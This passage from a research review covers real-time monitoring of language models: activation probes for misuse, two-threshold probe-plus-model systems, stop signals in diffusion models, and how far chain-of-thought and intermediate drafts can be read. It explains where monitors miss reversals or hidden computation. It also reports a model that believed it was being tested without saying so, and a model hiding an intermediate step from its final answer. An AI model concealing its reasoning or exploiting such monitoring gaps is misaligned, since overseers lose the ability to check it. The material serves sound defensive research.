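| Either of two independent readings | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |

The correlated row assumes that the second reading repeats half of the first reading's false alarms and 95 percent of its correct alarms. Two readings of the same run by the same probe could easily overlap this much, because a harmless request that sounds dangerous may raise the score both times.

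Requiring both readings to indicate compliance before raising an alarm also misses a kind of reversal that late readings are meant to catch. If a model is heading for refusal at the end of the prompt and later complies, an accurate early reading indicates refusal, so the combined rule raises no alarm. Raising an alarm when either reading indicates compliance would catch that case, but it would produce nearly twice as many false alarms as a single reading.

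Many of the false alarms may involve harmful requests that the model refuses. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests are harmful and the model answers 100 of them, a perfect detector of harmful requests would flag all 1,000, but the model would answer only 10 percent of those. To stop harmful answers while letting refusals through, a monitor needs a signal that changes when the model refuses.

### Monitors that follow a request and its answer

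*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network that carries memory from one token to the next and produces a score at every token. A language model split the training conversations into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labeled each chunk separately, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it have opposite labels. The score should rise during the request, fall if Beam refuses, and rise again if Beam later starts to help.

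The researchers set the alarm threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The probe then detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a language model that monitored the text. Running the probe on one extra processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users.

They also replayed recorded attempts to misuse Beam and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. They counted an attempt as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any time before the response ended. The estimate doesn't measure how much harmful text Beam had written before the alarm, which is what matters most if users see the words as they appear.

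Google DeepMind has chosen the earliest possible reading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for cyberattack requests in the user's input alone. The work informed the probes that the company now runs in public versions of its Gemini model. They also tested a system in which the probe settles clear cases itself and passes the rest to a language model:

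$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow}, & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model}, & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag}, & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two thresholds. When the system sent about 8 percent of inputs to the language model, its error rate was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every input.

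A language model reading text probably makes different mistakes from a probe reading activations, so this pairing should be closer to the independent case in the table than two readings by one probe would be. But both parts of the system process only the request, so they can't detect whether Gemini goes on to refuse. Kramár and colleagues list probes on outputs as future work. They also found that probes trained on short inputs became less accurate on long ones. Late readings may have the same problem, because the context grows as the model writes.

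*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic's comparable system classifies the request and the answer together. It also reads activations from every layer, while Google DeepMind's reads only one middle layer.

A developer can monitor at different moments for different purposes. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs two kinds of probe on live traffic. Inline probes can stop a request before the next token, but the model has to wait for them. Other probes run alongside the model and lose data if they fall behind, unless the operator chooses to slow the model instead. Inline probes suit decisions about whether to stop an answer, while the others could record how readings change over a run. Missing data could hide a brief reversal, so a study of reversals would need the option that slows the model.

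### A stop signal at every denoising step

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, trained masked diffusion models to flag harmful answers themselves. They blanked out a random share of the tokens in harmful answers and trained the model to predict the end-of-text token at every blank. On safe answers, the model learned to restore the original words as usual. Because the share of blanks ranged from almost none to all, the model was trained to stop both early and late in generation.

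They chose this approach after repeating Qi and colleagues' comparison of safety-trained and base models, this time by denoising step. They used LLaDA and 150 harmful requests, with harmful answers already partly filled in. Safety training had changed the predictions strongly in the first steps and much less afterward. The same decline appeared when the blanks were filled from left to right, in order of confidence, or at random. The random order is the most informative because it breaks the usual link between a token's step and its position, so the step matters independently of position. After the new training, the difference from the base model remained large throughout generation.

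The next table shows the results in percentages. The figures for harmful answers are averages over five kinds of test, from direct requests to cases where part of a harmful answer is already in place. The harmless requests are the 70 longest in a collection designed to sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Long harmless requests answered, before | Long harmless requests answered, after |
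|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2 | 6.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4 | 9.1 | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Dream | 40.2 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 12.9 |

The safety gains are large, but the effect on harmless requests is uncertain. After training, LLaDA answered six fewer of the 70 long harmless requests, while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more. The trained models answered all of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are shorter. Their math scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points.

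The probability of the end-of-text token also works as a warning signal throughout generation. It is high from the start when a request is openly harmful, but when the purpose is less obvious, it can stay low and then jump as harmful content emerges. In one example, the model writes a compliant first sentence and then stops. The text changes from complying to stopping, but the likely outcome may not have changed. Stopping can't remove the sentence already written, so the provider would have to withhold it.

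Jeung and colleagues tested an early version of the alarm on LLaDA-1.5. It rejects a request if the end-of-text token has a high enough probability at the leftmost blank on the first denoising step. With a threshold of 0.9, the model refused harmful requests six times as fast, but it also rejected 1.6 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. The trained models answered all of those prompts when allowed to finish, so the early check caused all of the wrongful rejections. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast and wrongful rejections somewhat more common. The speed test used only harmful requests, so the overall speedup would be far smaller on ordinary traffic.

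### Recovery that does not reach the text

Other models have no trained stop signal, so a monitor has to find one in the activations. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (ICML 2026), Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues developed an internal signal that tracks refusal from step to step. In some harmful answers, they found what they call incomplete internal recovery, which is not visible in the text. The name suggests that the model's internal state moves back toward refusal, but not far enough to change the answer. Only resampling could show whether refusal ever became likely.

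In a comparison of autoregressive and diffusion generation, the sampling method played a central part in safety, separate from what the model had learned to represent. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues slightly reduced harmful answers from LLaDA by changing only the order in which the sampler accepted tokens. Developers may therefore need to reset a monitor's threshold when they change the sampler, even if the model stays the same.

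Rahimi and colleagues also built a detector from their signal. It worked on kinds of misuse attempts that were absent from its training data, and it performed about as well as the best existing detectors. It added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defenses require, so a developer could check every step. Its usefulness on ordinary traffic would depend mostly on its false-alarm rate, which can't be determined from its ranking against other detectors.

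### What DiffusionGemma hides from a reader

A monitor that reads text can follow a model only at the points where its computation produces something readable. Engels and colleagues measured the gaps between those points in DiffusionGemma using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that contains no readable state. The chain ends at every new token in an autoregressive model, because each token is readable. In DiffusionGemma, it can run through as many as 48 passes, unless the draft and the summary of predictions that link the passes count as readable.

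| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, autoregressive | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between passes are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The 28.6 figure is a worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, which would make the true figure about a third as large, or roughly ten times Gemma 4's. The 1.1 figure depends on the finding that a few probable words per position can replace the summary. To benefit, a monitor would have to save and read those words at every pass.

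Engels and colleagues also tested how much a monitor can learn from the finished response, including its reasoning. In some tests, they changed the prompt in a way that altered the model's behavior, then checked whether the monitor could detect the influence. In others, a problem could be solved only by one of a few known methods, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, although DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which earlier research suggests makes monitoring harder.

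That similarity may not extend to short refusals. The responses in these tests spanned many canvases, so the monitor had finished text to read along the way. A refusal that fits on one canvas could change several times before the monitor has any finished text to read.

Readable drafts also don't fully explain how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues distinguish "variable transparency", the ability to understand each intermediate state, from "algorithmic transparency", the ability to reconstruct the process from those states. In one example, they asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the 3 didn't appear in the finished answer.

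In a refusal, a monitor reading the drafts might likewise see "can" become "cannot" between two passes, but every other position may have changed at the same time. To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to restore the earlier draft, alter one part and run the model again. The self-correction on the square-numbers question raises the same difficulty because the explanation and the answer developed together.

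Engels, McDougall and colleagues conclude in an Alignment Forum summary that DiffusionGemma is not significantly less transparent than Gemma overall, but is less transparent in the algorithmic sense. They recommend similar audits for any new design that does more of its reasoning outside readable text, because many arguments that a model is safe to release depend on monitoring its chain of thought.

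### Deliberation after the outcome is locked

Most of the swings in stance that Ri and colleagues examined began after the outcome was locked, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the text leans toward compliance would flag many passages that don't affect the outcome. Missing a harmful answer is more dangerous, and a monitor that relies on the stance of the text may do so if the reasoning turns to arguments for refusal after the model has locked on compliance.

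The text can still show how the model interprets the request, which rule it is considering or what it plans to do, which may be useful even if the decision came much earlier. After an incident, investigators could resample the chain to find where the outcome became fixed, then focus on the text before that point. The cause is more likely to be there than in later deliberation, though it may also be in the prompt. A live monitor can't do this during the run.

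Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes reading activations directly more urgent. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

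*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make such translations. One language model puts an activation into words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

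The training does not reward a description for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. A translation has the same limit as a probe for refusals, because an intention to refuse at one moment may not last.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also describes a combination of methods, used to monitor models inside the company, where the main concern is misbehavior by the models themselves. Activation probes run first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, people. Starting with the checks that take the least compute and labor makes sense when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked every alarm from a single probe would see about 55 false alarms for each correct one. Adding an independent second check with the same accuracy before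 the reviewer would reduce that to about three.
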